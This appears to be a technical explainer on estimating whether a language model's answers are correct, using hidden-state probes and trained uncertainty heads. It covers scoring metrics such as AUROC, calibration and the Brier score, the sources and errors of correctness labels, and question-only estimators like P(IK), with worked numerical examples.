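# Predicting whether a language model's answer is correct from its hidden states and from trained uncertainty heads

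## What these estimators predict and how they are scored

Correctness estimation from hidden states predicts whether a language model's answer is right, using the numbers the model computes while producing it. The estimator is usually a small classifier trained on graded answers, often thousands of them. It gives each new answer a probability of being correct. Its main use is catching "hallucinations", which are fluent but false answers. These methods need access to the model's internals, so most published work uses models whose weights anyone can download.

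Suppose someone asks a model which country the town of Hungerford is in, and the model answers "Ireland". A classifier takes the model's activations at that point and outputs 0.30, a 30% chance that the answer is right. (Hungerford is in England.) The application could then withhold the answer, look up the town, or pass the question to a person. We can't judge the 0.30 from this answer alone, because the answer is either right or wrong, so such estimates have to be judged over hundreds of graded answers.

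### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes the vector. Each layer computes an update from this token and the tokens before it and adds the update to the vector; researchers call the running total the residual stream. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a common size for 8 billion parameters, a 20-token answer produces 640 hidden states, and an estimator normally uses only one or a few of them. Because each update uses only the current and earlier tokens, a hidden state at the end of the question cannot depend on which answer the model samples afterwards.

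Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) set out the task in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. The model answers a question, and a grader compares the answer with a reference and labels it 1 for correct or 0 for wrong. The estimator uses a hidden state h from a chosen layer and token to estimate P(correct), the probability that the label is 1, without a search engine or a second model. Each model needs its own set of labels because different models make different mistakes.

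The commonest estimator is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states while they leave the model itself unchanged. In its logistic-regression form the probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

P(correct) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of −0.85 gives the 0.30 of the Hungerford example, and a sum of 0 would give 0.5. Training picks the weights w and the constant b that make the graded labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights, because 4,096 weights can fit many chance patterns in a few thousand answers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this form to predict whether a hidden state copied from a run with step-by-step reasoning into a run without it will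 produce the right answer. It also gives the usual argument for keeping the probe linear, that such a simple classifier can pick up what a state encodes but can hardly learn the task on its own.

The other simple probe needs nothing beyond two averages. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, average the hidden states that go with correct answers, average those that go with wrong ones, and take the difference as the direction w. With μ as the midpoint between the two averages, a new hidden state gets the score

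score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and correct answers averaged (3, 1) while wrong ones averaged (1, 1). The direction from wrong to correct is (2, 0), and the midpoint is (2, 1). A new state at (2.5, 4) scores +0.5 because it lies half a unit past the midpoint in that direction. Its second number doesn't affect the score because both groups have the same average there. The score is a signed distance, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues do not convert to a probability. On TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, the method gave robust results with 160 examples, and with 2,560 it matched its results with the full set of 48,540.

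### The training recipe

Whatever the probe, the recipe changes little from paper to paper.

1. Put many questions to the model, of a difficulty that yields plenty of right and plenty of wrong answers.
2. Store the hidden states from each run at the layers and tokens of interest.
3. Grade each answer, against a reference or (for code) by running tests.
4. Fit a probe for each layer on one part of the questions, and keep the layer that does best on a second part.
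5. Test that probe on questions that played no role in the fitting or the choice of layer.

Running the model takes nearly all the computation. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used about 160 hours of GPU time, most of it to collect activations, and then trained each probe in under three minutes on a CPU.

The last step is easy to get wrong when the data contain several answers to each question. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) reports making this mistake in an earlier paper on the same model. Kirin had built several rows from each source item and then split the rows at random, so the training data included rows closely related to the test rows, which inflated the results. Splitting by question avoids this by keeping all the data for a question in either the training set or the test set.

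### Ranking scores: AUROC and PR-AUC

Accuracy can be a misleading score for a probe. If a model is right 94% of the time, a probe that labels every answer as correct is also 94% accurate. Most papers therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives about 0.5.

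Suppose a probe gives three correct answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. That makes six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher score in five of them, all except the pair of 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as one half instead of one. Only the order of the scores matters, so the signed distances from the difference-of-means probe work as well as probabilities.

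AUROC also keeps its chance level of 0.5 however rare correct answers are, but it gets noisy when there are few of them. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict their own errors and tested them on 62 easy programming problems. They report an AUROC of 80.0% for Llama 2 7B, but that model solved only two of the problems (3.2%), so the figure depends on how the estimator scored those two programs. Kirin set a minimum of 30 wrong answers in advance and, when a test on school mathematics produced only 21, ran a larger test.

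PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, treats wrong answers as things to find. Start by flagging the most suspicious answer and work down the list. At each point precision is the share of flagged answers that really are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong answers flagged so far. In the five-answer example the first flag (0.2) is a real error, the second (0.4) a false alarm, and the third (0.6) a real error again. Precision at the two finds is 1 and 2/3, which average to 0.83. That this equals the AUROC is a coincidence, and the chance level is different: two of the five answers are wrong, so random flagging would be right two times in five at any cut-off. Chance for PR-AUC is the error rate. A PR-AUC of 0.40 is worthless here and would be excellent for a model that errs 5% of the time. (If a paper treats correct answers as the things to find, chance is the accuracy instead.)

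The extra measure is useful when errors are rare. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a detector that catches 80% of the wrong answers and falsely flags 10% of the right ones will flag 40 errors and 95 correct answers. Its AUROC would look good, but about seven in ten of its flags would be false alarms. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, reports both measures for this reason.

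### Calibration

An estimator is calibrated if the answers to which it gives 30% turn out right 30% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into bins by their estimated probability, take the gap in each bin between the average estimate and the actual share correct, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average estimate − share correct|

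An ECE of zero is perfect. An estimator can rank answers well and still have a high ECE. Dividing the five scores above by ten gives 0.09, 0.07, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.02, which keeps their order and so leaves the AUROC at 0.83. With ten equal bins, all five now fall into the lowest one, where the average estimate is 0.056 and the share correct is 0.60, so the ECE is 0.54. Conversely, an estimator that gave all five answers 0.60 would have an ECE of zero but would not help anyone choose between them.

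On programming problems, Kapoor and colleagues' fine-tuning improved ranking but not calibration. Compared with asking the model, it raised AUROC for Mistral 7B Instruct from 47.1% to 70.2%, while ECE got slightly worse, rising from 52.7% to 56.1%. They had already applied temperature scaling, the standard correction, which divides the sum inside the sigmoid by a constant chosen on held-out data. This can make the probabilities more or less extreme but cannot reorder them. The held-out data contained no programming, and the chosen constant did not suit code.

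Some training sets bias the probe's probabilities. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces facts from a model's training data to its outputs, trains its probe on exactly one correct and one wrong answer per question, so half of the training answers are correct. For a model that is right one time in five, the probe's probabilities will be too high, though this doesn't necessarily make its ranking of answers worse.

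A few papers instead report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports 0.157 for a probe on Qwen3 1.7B and 0.121 for one on the 14B version, and calls the probe reasonably calibrated. These scores are hard to interpret without the model's accuracy. If a model is right 86% of the time, an estimator that gave every answer 0.86 would score 0.12 against right-or-wrong outcomes, even though it would not distinguish between any of the answers.

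### Pooled and within-question scores

The scoring described so far pools the answers to all questions, so an estimator can score well without taking any account of the answers. For example, a model might be sampled ten times on each of two questions, getting the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. An estimator that uses only the question could give 0.9 to every answer to the easy one and 0.1 to every answer to the hard one. Of the 100 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer in the pool, it would rank 81 properly, tie 18 and get one backwards. Its AUROC would be 0.90 and its ECE would be zero.

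A within-question comparison removes that option by pairing a correct answer with a wrong answer to the same question. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole measure on this comparison. For each question, it computes the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores strictly higher, then averages these shares over questions. Its example question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The scores for six candidate answers from Gemma 2 9B are shown below.

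| Candidate | Correct? | Token probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

This is a single example, chosen to illustrate a point. It also shows how much ranking and calibration can differ, since the probe gives the correct answer "Volvo" an 8% chance of being correct and still gets a perfect ranking score.

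Gekhman and colleagues prefer this measure because success on pooled answers may reflect only the model's uncertainty, which an estimator can detect even if the model has not stored the right answer. The pooled score is still the relevant one for deciding which of a day's answers to check by hand, and question difficulty is a good signal for that task. Difficulty is useless for picking the best of several answers to one question, because it is the same for all of them.

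Kirin reports both a pooled AUROC and a comparison of answers to the same question. A probe on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning about logic puzzles, before any answer appears, reached a pooled AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. Much of the probe's score could have come from detecting how hard each puzzle was. On a second set of puzzles, the probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of same-question pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for token confidence combined with facts about the question. There were only 73 such pairs, because a question counts only if the model gets it right on some tries and wrong on others.

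### The cheap baselines

A probe costs labels, access to internals and a round of training, so it has to beat the signals that come almost free.

An obvious confidence estimate is token probability, the probability the model assigned to its own answer, calculated as the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The product shrinks with length. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59 and twenty give 0.12, even though the model is equally sure of each token. Researchers address this by averaging over tokens or by using only the least likely token. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the probability of an idea is also spread over all the ways of phrasing it, which averaging does not correct.

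P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the probability a model gives to "True" when it is shown the question and its proposed answer and asked whether the answer is true or false. It beat token probability in every setting Gekhman and colleagues tested, but it is erratic elsewhere. With Mistral 7B Instruct, Orgad and colleagues got 0.66 from it on TriviaQA and 0.45, below chance, on a test of pronouns and gender stereotypes. Their TriviaQA results also show that a fair comparison with a baseline depends on which tokens the baseline uses. A probe on the last token of the response scored 0.71, compared with 0.63 for the lowest token score (before conversion to a probability), but the baseline rose to 0.75 when they used only the tokens that state the answer.

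Answer length can also predict errors, because longer answers tend to be wrong more often. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) attributes this to models' tendency to ramble when they don't have the answer. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the hallucination rate on one dataset climbs from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of responses to 0.85 in the longest. *The Illusion of Progress* used length alone as a detector on TriviaQA. For Mistral 7B it reached an AUROC of 0.729, close to the 0.765 of semantic entropy, which measures how much repeatedly sampled answers differ in meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B, length reached only 0.640, against 0.849 for semantic entropy. Prompt length can be predictive too. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC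 of 0.881 for a probe that predicts whether a program will pass its tests, against a baseline of 0.657 for prompt length alone.

One way to handle a strong baseline is to remove the signal it uses. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matches hallucinated and sound answers by length, after which a length-only classifier scores between 0.500 and 0.530. Another way is to add the hidden states to the baseline and measure the gain. On Kirin's second set of logic puzzles, a baseline of token confidence plus facts about the question gave a pooled AUROC of 0.681, the hidden states alone gave 0.683, and the two together gave 0.734. The 95% interval for the gain of 0.053 over the baseline runs from −0.006 to 0.109, and Kirin calls the gain unresolved.

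## Where the correctness labels come from

A probe learns to predict the labels it is trained on, including the wrong ones. If a grader marked every answer longer than ten words as incorrect, the probe would learn to detect long answers, and it would get an excellent score when tested with the same grader. Researchers get their labels from six main sources, which differ in cost and in the errors they introduce.

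| Label source | Cost | Fails right answers when | Passes wrong answers when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with a reference answer | almost none | the wording or length differs from the reference | most words match, or the answer lists several candidates |
| Grading by a stronger model | a model call per answer | the answer adds details that the reference lacks | a weak grader overlooks a false detail |
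| Human annotation | paid work on every answer | the annotator misreads the answer or can't confirm it | a false detail looks plausible |
| Unit tests for code | writing the tests once | a test demands more than the task did | no test covers the faulty case |
| Web search by a model | many searches per response | the search finds no evidence | a web page repeats the error |
| Ready-made statements | almost none | rarely | rarely, but the model didn't write the text |

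(Some estimators learn from other targets, such as the share of a question's sampled answers that are right, or the entropy of those samples. Later sections cover them.)

### Answer keys and word overlap

The easiest way to grade a free-text answer is to check whether it contains the reference answer. Kapoor and colleagues point out that this test rejects "NYC" when the reference is "New York City", and accepts a wordy answer that includes several wrong candidates along with the right one.

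Overlap scores are less rigid. Token F1 combines precision (P), the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, with recall (R), the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

ROUGE-L, a measure from summarization research, does the same but counts only words that occur in the same order. A cut-off, often 0.3 or 0.5, then converts the score into a label of right or wrong.

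If the reference for the earlier question about Hungerford is "England", the correct answer "The town of Hungerford is in England" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/7, so its F1 is 0.25 and it fails at either cut-off. If the reference were "The town is in England", the wrong answer "The town is in Ireland" would match four words out of five and pass with an F1 of 0.8.

No single cut-off solves this. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found that the best cut-off depends on the dataset and on how wordy the model is. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) compared automatic graders with human labels on 900 answers from three small open models. The ROUGE-L cut-offs that agreed best with the human labels were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the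 usual ones. Even with these cut-offs, ROUGE-L labelled 83 of Mistral 7B's 153 wrong answers as correct.

### Grading by a stronger model

Many recent papers give a stronger model the question, the reference answer and the answer to be graded, and ask it whether that answer is correct. Kapoor and colleagues' prompt presents the answer as a student's and tells the grader to forgive differences of format but to fail a student who gives two different answers. They compared the model's overall accuracy under automatic and human grading on five subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Substring matching differed from the human figure by 16.8 percentage points on average, GPT-3.5 Turbo by 8.7 and GPT-4 by 4.5. GPT-4 was within four points on four of the subjects but 14.5 points off in philosophy. Errors on individual answers may well be more frequent than these differences, because a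 right answer marked wrong and a wrong answer marked right cancel out in the total.

A stronger grader doesn't help much if it treats a short answer key as complete. If the model answers "Hungerford is a market town in Berkshire, England" and the key doesn't mention Berkshire, a grader that requires support for every detail marks the answer wrong, while one that checks only for contradictions and false details marks it right. Valjakka and colleagues tried both kinds of instructions on the same answers. Of the 147 Mistral 7B answers that the human annotator had accepted, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 under the strict instructions and 40 when told to accept true additions. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 28 and 24 respectively, so two strong models can apply the same vague instruction very differently. To check that the added details caused the rejections, Valjakka and colleagues removed them from the answers.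 The share of correct answers rejected under the strict instructions fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

Weak graders instead accept too many wrong answers. When instructed to accept answers that added true information, Llama 3 8B marked 117 of Mistral 7B's 153 wrong answers as correct.

Published agreement rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which answers were graded and under what instructions. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini agreed with the human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It almost never marked a wrong answer correct, but it marked 8.5% of the correct answers wrong, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. On Valjakka and colleagues' 900 model-written answers, the same grader's agreement was 86% with the instructions that accept true additions and 70% with the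 strict ones, based on the error counts in their paper. For models that answer questions about images, *HALP* (2026) reports that GPT-4 matched the human consensus on 97% of 200 answers.

### People, tests and web searches

Automatic graders are judged against human annotation, but people also disagree. Two annotators in Valjakka and colleagues' study reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The best automatic grader reached 0.78. Some human studies also drop ambiguous answers. *HaluNet* (2025), which trains a detector on internal signals, removed 16 from its human-labelled test and kept 284.

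Human annotators' labels also depend on the instructions they are given. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators to ignore their own knowledge and judge only whether the answer meant the same as the reference, while Valjakka and colleagues allowed theirs to look things up. An outdated reference answer would therefore produce wrong labels in the first study but might not in the second.

Code and mathematics tasks can avoid this problem. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* recommends tasks with an exact check because the same answer always gets the same label, with no prompt or cut-off to choose. Programs are usually checked with unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input, so a "wrong" label is often more reliable than a "correct"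 one.

Long factual responses have no answer key, and they mix true and false details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet pick out names, dates, citations and similar details, and search the web for evidence on each. They counted a detail as fabricated if the search results contradicted it or provided too little information, so a true but obscure detail can be mislabeled. One human annotator agreed with the labels on 84% of 50 details. The researchers also planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The pipeline caught 80.6% of them, but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. The researchers call the method expensive, and released their labels for reuse.

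### Ready-made statements: SAPLMA and its critics

Another way to avoid grading is to start from statements already known to be true or false. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) did this in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* for an influential early probe, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations). They took tables of cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies and turned the entries into sentences, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". To make a false version, they used the value from another row, so hydrogen might get the atomic number 34. For a sixth topic, ChatGPT generated well-known scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them. The full dataset has 6,084 statements, about half of them true.

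They ran each statement through OPT-6.7B or Llama 2 7B and recorded hidden states from five of the 32 layers. They trained SAPLMA, a small neural network with three hidden layers, on the states from five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2, against 50% for guessing. The same network reached only 54% on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and much smaller language model, so a simple classifier could tell little about whether a statement was true from its wording alone.

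Azaria and Mitchell also had OPT write 245 sentences, which three people fact-checked. SAPLMA's accuracy on these was at most 64%, and it classified about 70% of them as true when only 49% were. Its AUROC was better, at 0.76, so much of the problem was the classification threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71%.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated the original experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and got nearly the same results. They objected to the data because random swaps produce falsehoods that a language model would hardly ever write, such as a zebra that flies to get around, so they built two harder datasets.

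For one dataset, they kept the sentence templates but chose false values to which the model assigned high probability. For example, the false symbol for tantalum changed from Cs to Tm. They also dropped facts that the model did not appear to have learned. On this dataset, the original kind of probe scored 74% for Llama 2, and one trained on the harder statements scored 77%. Both scores are lower than 83% but well above chance.

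The other dataset used the model's own answers to TriviaQA questions, with ten answers sampled per question and graded by GPT-4o mini. It included only the questions that the model got right about half the time. Average accuracy fell to between 55% and 59%, depending on the model and layer.

The change of text doesn't account for all of that drop. Each question had five right and five wrong answers, so the probe couldn't use question difficulty, which made this close to the within-question comparison. The labels also came from an imperfect grader. Obeso and colleagues kept both easy and hard questions, and their linear probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but the second shows that a probe can do well on text the model wrote. Servedio and colleagues' results undermine the use of template statements as evidence that a probe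 will do well on such text.

### Why the model's own text is different

The difference comes from the texts and their context, because a model that reads a text computes the same hidden states, apart from rounding, as it did when it wrote that text after the same prompt. A model picks each token from those it assigns high probability, so its own errors tend to be made of likely tokens. "Tantalum has the symbol Cs" contains a token that the model gave a low probability, and the hidden state at that point can reflect the mismatch. A probe that learns to detect such unlikely tokens will do well on swapped facts and may miss the model's own mistakes. The context also differs, since an answer follows a question and a template statement stands alone.

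*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of failure in tasks where the model must stick to a given source. Probes trained on errors that people had edited into a text generalized poorly to errors that the model had made. Obeso and colleagues' results suggest that the kind of error matters more than which model made it. For Mistral Small 24B, a probe trained on labelled responses from Llama 3.1 8B and one trained on Mistral's own responses had AUROCs within 0.02 of each other. Surprise can't be the whole explanation, though, because Servedio and colleagues' probe lost only a few points when it moved from random swaps to plausible ones.

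### What random label errors do to AUROC

Suppose a fraction *a* of the "correct" labels and a fraction *b* of the "wrong" labels are mistaken, independently of the detector's score. AUROC compares pairs of answers, one labelled correct and one labelled wrong. In each pair, both labels are right, one is mistaken, or both are mistaken.

- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The detector ranks the pair properly as often as its true AUROC.
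- Both labels are mistaken, with probability ab. The pair is upside down, so the detector appears to succeed only when it fails.
- One label is mistaken. Both answers are then really right or both really wrong, and the result is a coin toss.

Adding these up gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(true AUROC − 0.5)

With a = b = 0.1, a detector with a true score of 0.90 gets a measured score of 0.82. Santilli and colleagues derive an equivalent result, and *Addressing Pitfalls* derives the case where every label has the same chance of being flipped. Every detector's score moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so with enough data their ranking stays the same.

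The shares a and b differ from the grader's own error rates, and the gap grows as models improve. If a grader misjudges 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, the grader marks 90 right answers as wrong, along with 90 that really are wrong. Half of the "wrong" labels are then mistaken, but only about 1% of the "correct" labels are, and a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.70.

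Real graders can make enough errors for this to matter. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4's errors in grading the Mistral 7B answers with the better instructions give a = 0.14 and b = 0.23. If these errors were random, a true score of 0.90 would be measured as 0.75.

By the same formula, even a perfect detector can't score above 1 − (a + b)/2. If 16% of each kind of label in Obeso and colleagues' data were wrong, as their human check might suggest, the maximum would be 0.84, but their best probe scored 0.90 on Llama 3.3 70B. The labels may be more accurate than the check suggests, since it covered only 50 details and the annotator could have been wrong. Or the probe may share some of the labelling model's mistakes, which the formula assumes it doesn't.

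### When grading errors follow length or topic

Grading errors that correlate with the detector's score can instead raise its measured AUROC. Suppose there are ten right and ten wrong answers, with five short and five long in each group. A detector that gives all short answers the same high score and all long answers the same low score has an AUROC of 0.50. If the grader marks every long answer wrong, only the five short right answers count as correct, while ten long and five short answers count as incorrect. The detector ranks the correct answers above the long incorrect ones and ties them with the short incorrect ones, so its AUROC rises to 0.83.

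*The Illusion of Progress* shows how large such effects can be. It tested six detectors on Mistral 7B's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, using correctness labels from two graders. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the model found its own tokens on average, had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with GPT-4o mini labels. Semantic entropy fell only from 0.836 to 0.729 and so moved from fourth place to first. Some scores rose, such as perplexity's for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, which went from 0.733 to 0.789. People checked 200 of the answers, deliberately including many on which the graders disagreed. Each grader flagged 96% of the wrong answers, but only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L flagged were wrong, compared with 74% for GPT-4o mini.

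Santilli and colleagues found the same reordering across four datasets, four models and eight detection methods, including trained probes. Answer length alone did well with the overlap graders but came last with the model graders. Researchers could therefore make a method look better by choosing a grader that favors it. *Addressing Pitfalls* tested this by choosing the grader and cut-off that most favored each method. The probability of the least likely token then ranked in the top three half the time, compared with one time in eight under a panel of model graders. The paper recommends scoring each detector against several model graders and averaging the results. Using four graders instead of one roughly halves the random variation, but averaging can't remove a bias they all share.

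A grader's errors can depend on topic as well as length. If a grader marks too many correct philosophy answers wrong, a probe can learn to recognize philosophy questions and give their answers low scores, which will improve its results on a test labelled by the same grader. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* raises this concern about its own labels and repeats its tests with a second model as grader. A human-labelled test set is a stronger check, because two language models may make the same errors.

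Benchmarks can also help separate the two kinds of error. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) supplies clean labels together with four noisy versions for training. One version comes from a model grader, and another flips labels at random. The other two imitate human error. One of these adopts a single annotator's dissenting labels, and the other mixes in dissenting labels from several annotators.

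### Refusals and the number of labels

A refusal such as "I don't know" is neither right nor wrong, and papers treat it differently. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, whereas Azaria and Mitchell removed sentences that made no factual claim. This choice can change the result a lot. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 refusals, and a detector flags every refusal but can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.75 if refusals count as errors and 0.50 if they are excluded.

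A probe needs a modest number of labels. Kapoor and colleagues found that 1,000 graded answers were enough for fine-tuning to beat methods without training, though their main runs used about 20,000. Obeso and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 from 2,000 labelled responses per model, each with many labelled details. The main constraint is usually the number of examples with the rarer label. A model that is right 95% of the time makes only 50 errors per 1,000 questions, and an imperfect grader can easily mark more than 50 correct answers wrong. Valjakka and colleagues advise checking any automatic grader on a small human-labelled sample first. For an accurate model, that sample should include plenty of the answers that the grader marks wrong, because its mistakes will be concentrated there.

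## Predicting success from the question alone

A question-only estimator uses a model's hidden states after it has processed the question to predict whether its answer will be correct. These states can reflect how hard the question is, whether the names in it are familiar, and whether the model is about to refuse, but not a mistake made partway through a sampled answer. The estimator needs only one pass over the prompt, so an application can look up the facts or switch to a stronger model before generating an answer.

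### P(IK) and its labels

Much of this work goes back to P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They added a value head to four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The head is a small extra output that turns the hidden state at the question's last token into a probability. Unlike training a probe, their method fine-tuned the whole model along with the head, so it could change the hidden states to improve the prediction.

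The training labels came from 30 answers that the model wrote to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1, where it picks each token with exactly the probability it computed. If 20 answers were right and 10 were wrong, the training set included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The output that best fits those 30 copies is 20/30, or 0.67, so the head learns to predict the model's success rate on the question.

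A success rate doesn't always measure knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks a number from that range at random.

The table compares the AUROCs of two heads for the 52-billion-parameter model, one trained only on trivia and the other on trivia, arithmetic, filling in missing words and writing Python functions. Neither head was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems.

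| Test task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing word in a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The trivia-trained head was well calibrated on trivia but often badly calibrated elsewhere, usually because its estimates were too low. On LAMBADA its estimates were low for nearly everything, and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5. Larger models generally had higher AUROCs on the new tasks and better calibration on trivia.

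The score also rose when the prompt included relevant information, although the training questions came without source material. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the 52B model had a P(IK) of 18%. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the score to 78%. Across TriviaQA, adding the relevant article raised the average score, and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

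Hints had a similar effect on GSM8K. P(IK) generally rose as the prompt included more of a correct solution. Hints that led to a wrong answer still raised it somewhat, but less than good hints did. Hints from unrelated problems lowered it. A fixed rating of the question's difficulty would not have changed with the hints, so P(IK) must also depend on the rest of the prompt.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) was specific to the model. They trained it on two 12B models, A and B, that had learned from different data, and compared the scores on questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average score was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. Each model's scores were higher on the questions it could answer, but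 only by about 0.06. Much of the score may reflect how hard a question is for both models.

### The ceiling on sampled answers

A question-only estimator gives every answer to a question the same score, so it can't pick the best of several answers.

Sampling also limits the pooled AUROC of a question-only estimator. Suppose a model gets half of its questions right 80% of the time and the other half right 20% of the time. The estimator does best by giving all answers to the easier questions one score and all answers to the harder questions a lower one. If we draw one correct and one wrong answer at random, the correct answer has a probability of 0.8 of coming from an easier question, and the wrong answer has the same probability of coming from a harder one.

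- The estimator ranks the pair properly if the correct answer is from an easier question and the wrong one from a harder question: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.
- It ties them if both come from the same group: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.
- It ranks them backwards if the correct answer is from a harder question and the wrong one from an easier question: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

With ties counting as half, the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. More training data cannot raise it, because the remaining error is due to chance.

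The same argument works for any mix of questions. Let p and q be the success rates of two questions drawn at random, and m the average success rate. Then

highest possible AUROC = 0.5 + (average of |p − q|) / (4m(1 − m))

In the example, |p − q| is 0.6 half the time and zero otherwise, so it averages 0.3. Since m is 0.5, the ceiling is again 0.80. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ceiling would be 0.83. It reaches 1 only if, for each question, the model is either always right or always wrong.

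The ceiling depends on the label, so AUROCs from different papers can have different maximums. Kadavath and colleagues labelled a question as known if more than half of its sampled answers were right. Each question has a single label under this scheme, so the limit of 0.80 doesn't apply. The limit also doesn't apply at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely token and gives one fixed answer to each question. Taking a majority vote over five samples raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it. If each question in the example has only one plausible wrong answer, voting changes the success rates from 80% and 20% to 94% and 6%, and the ceiling rises to 0.94.

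Some researchers train probes on the same hidden state, taken before the model answers, to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness labels. Semantic entropy is also a property of the question. If a probe on finished answers performs better than is possible from the question alone, it must be using information about the answer. Otherwise, it might be relying on the question.

### A direction trained on trivia

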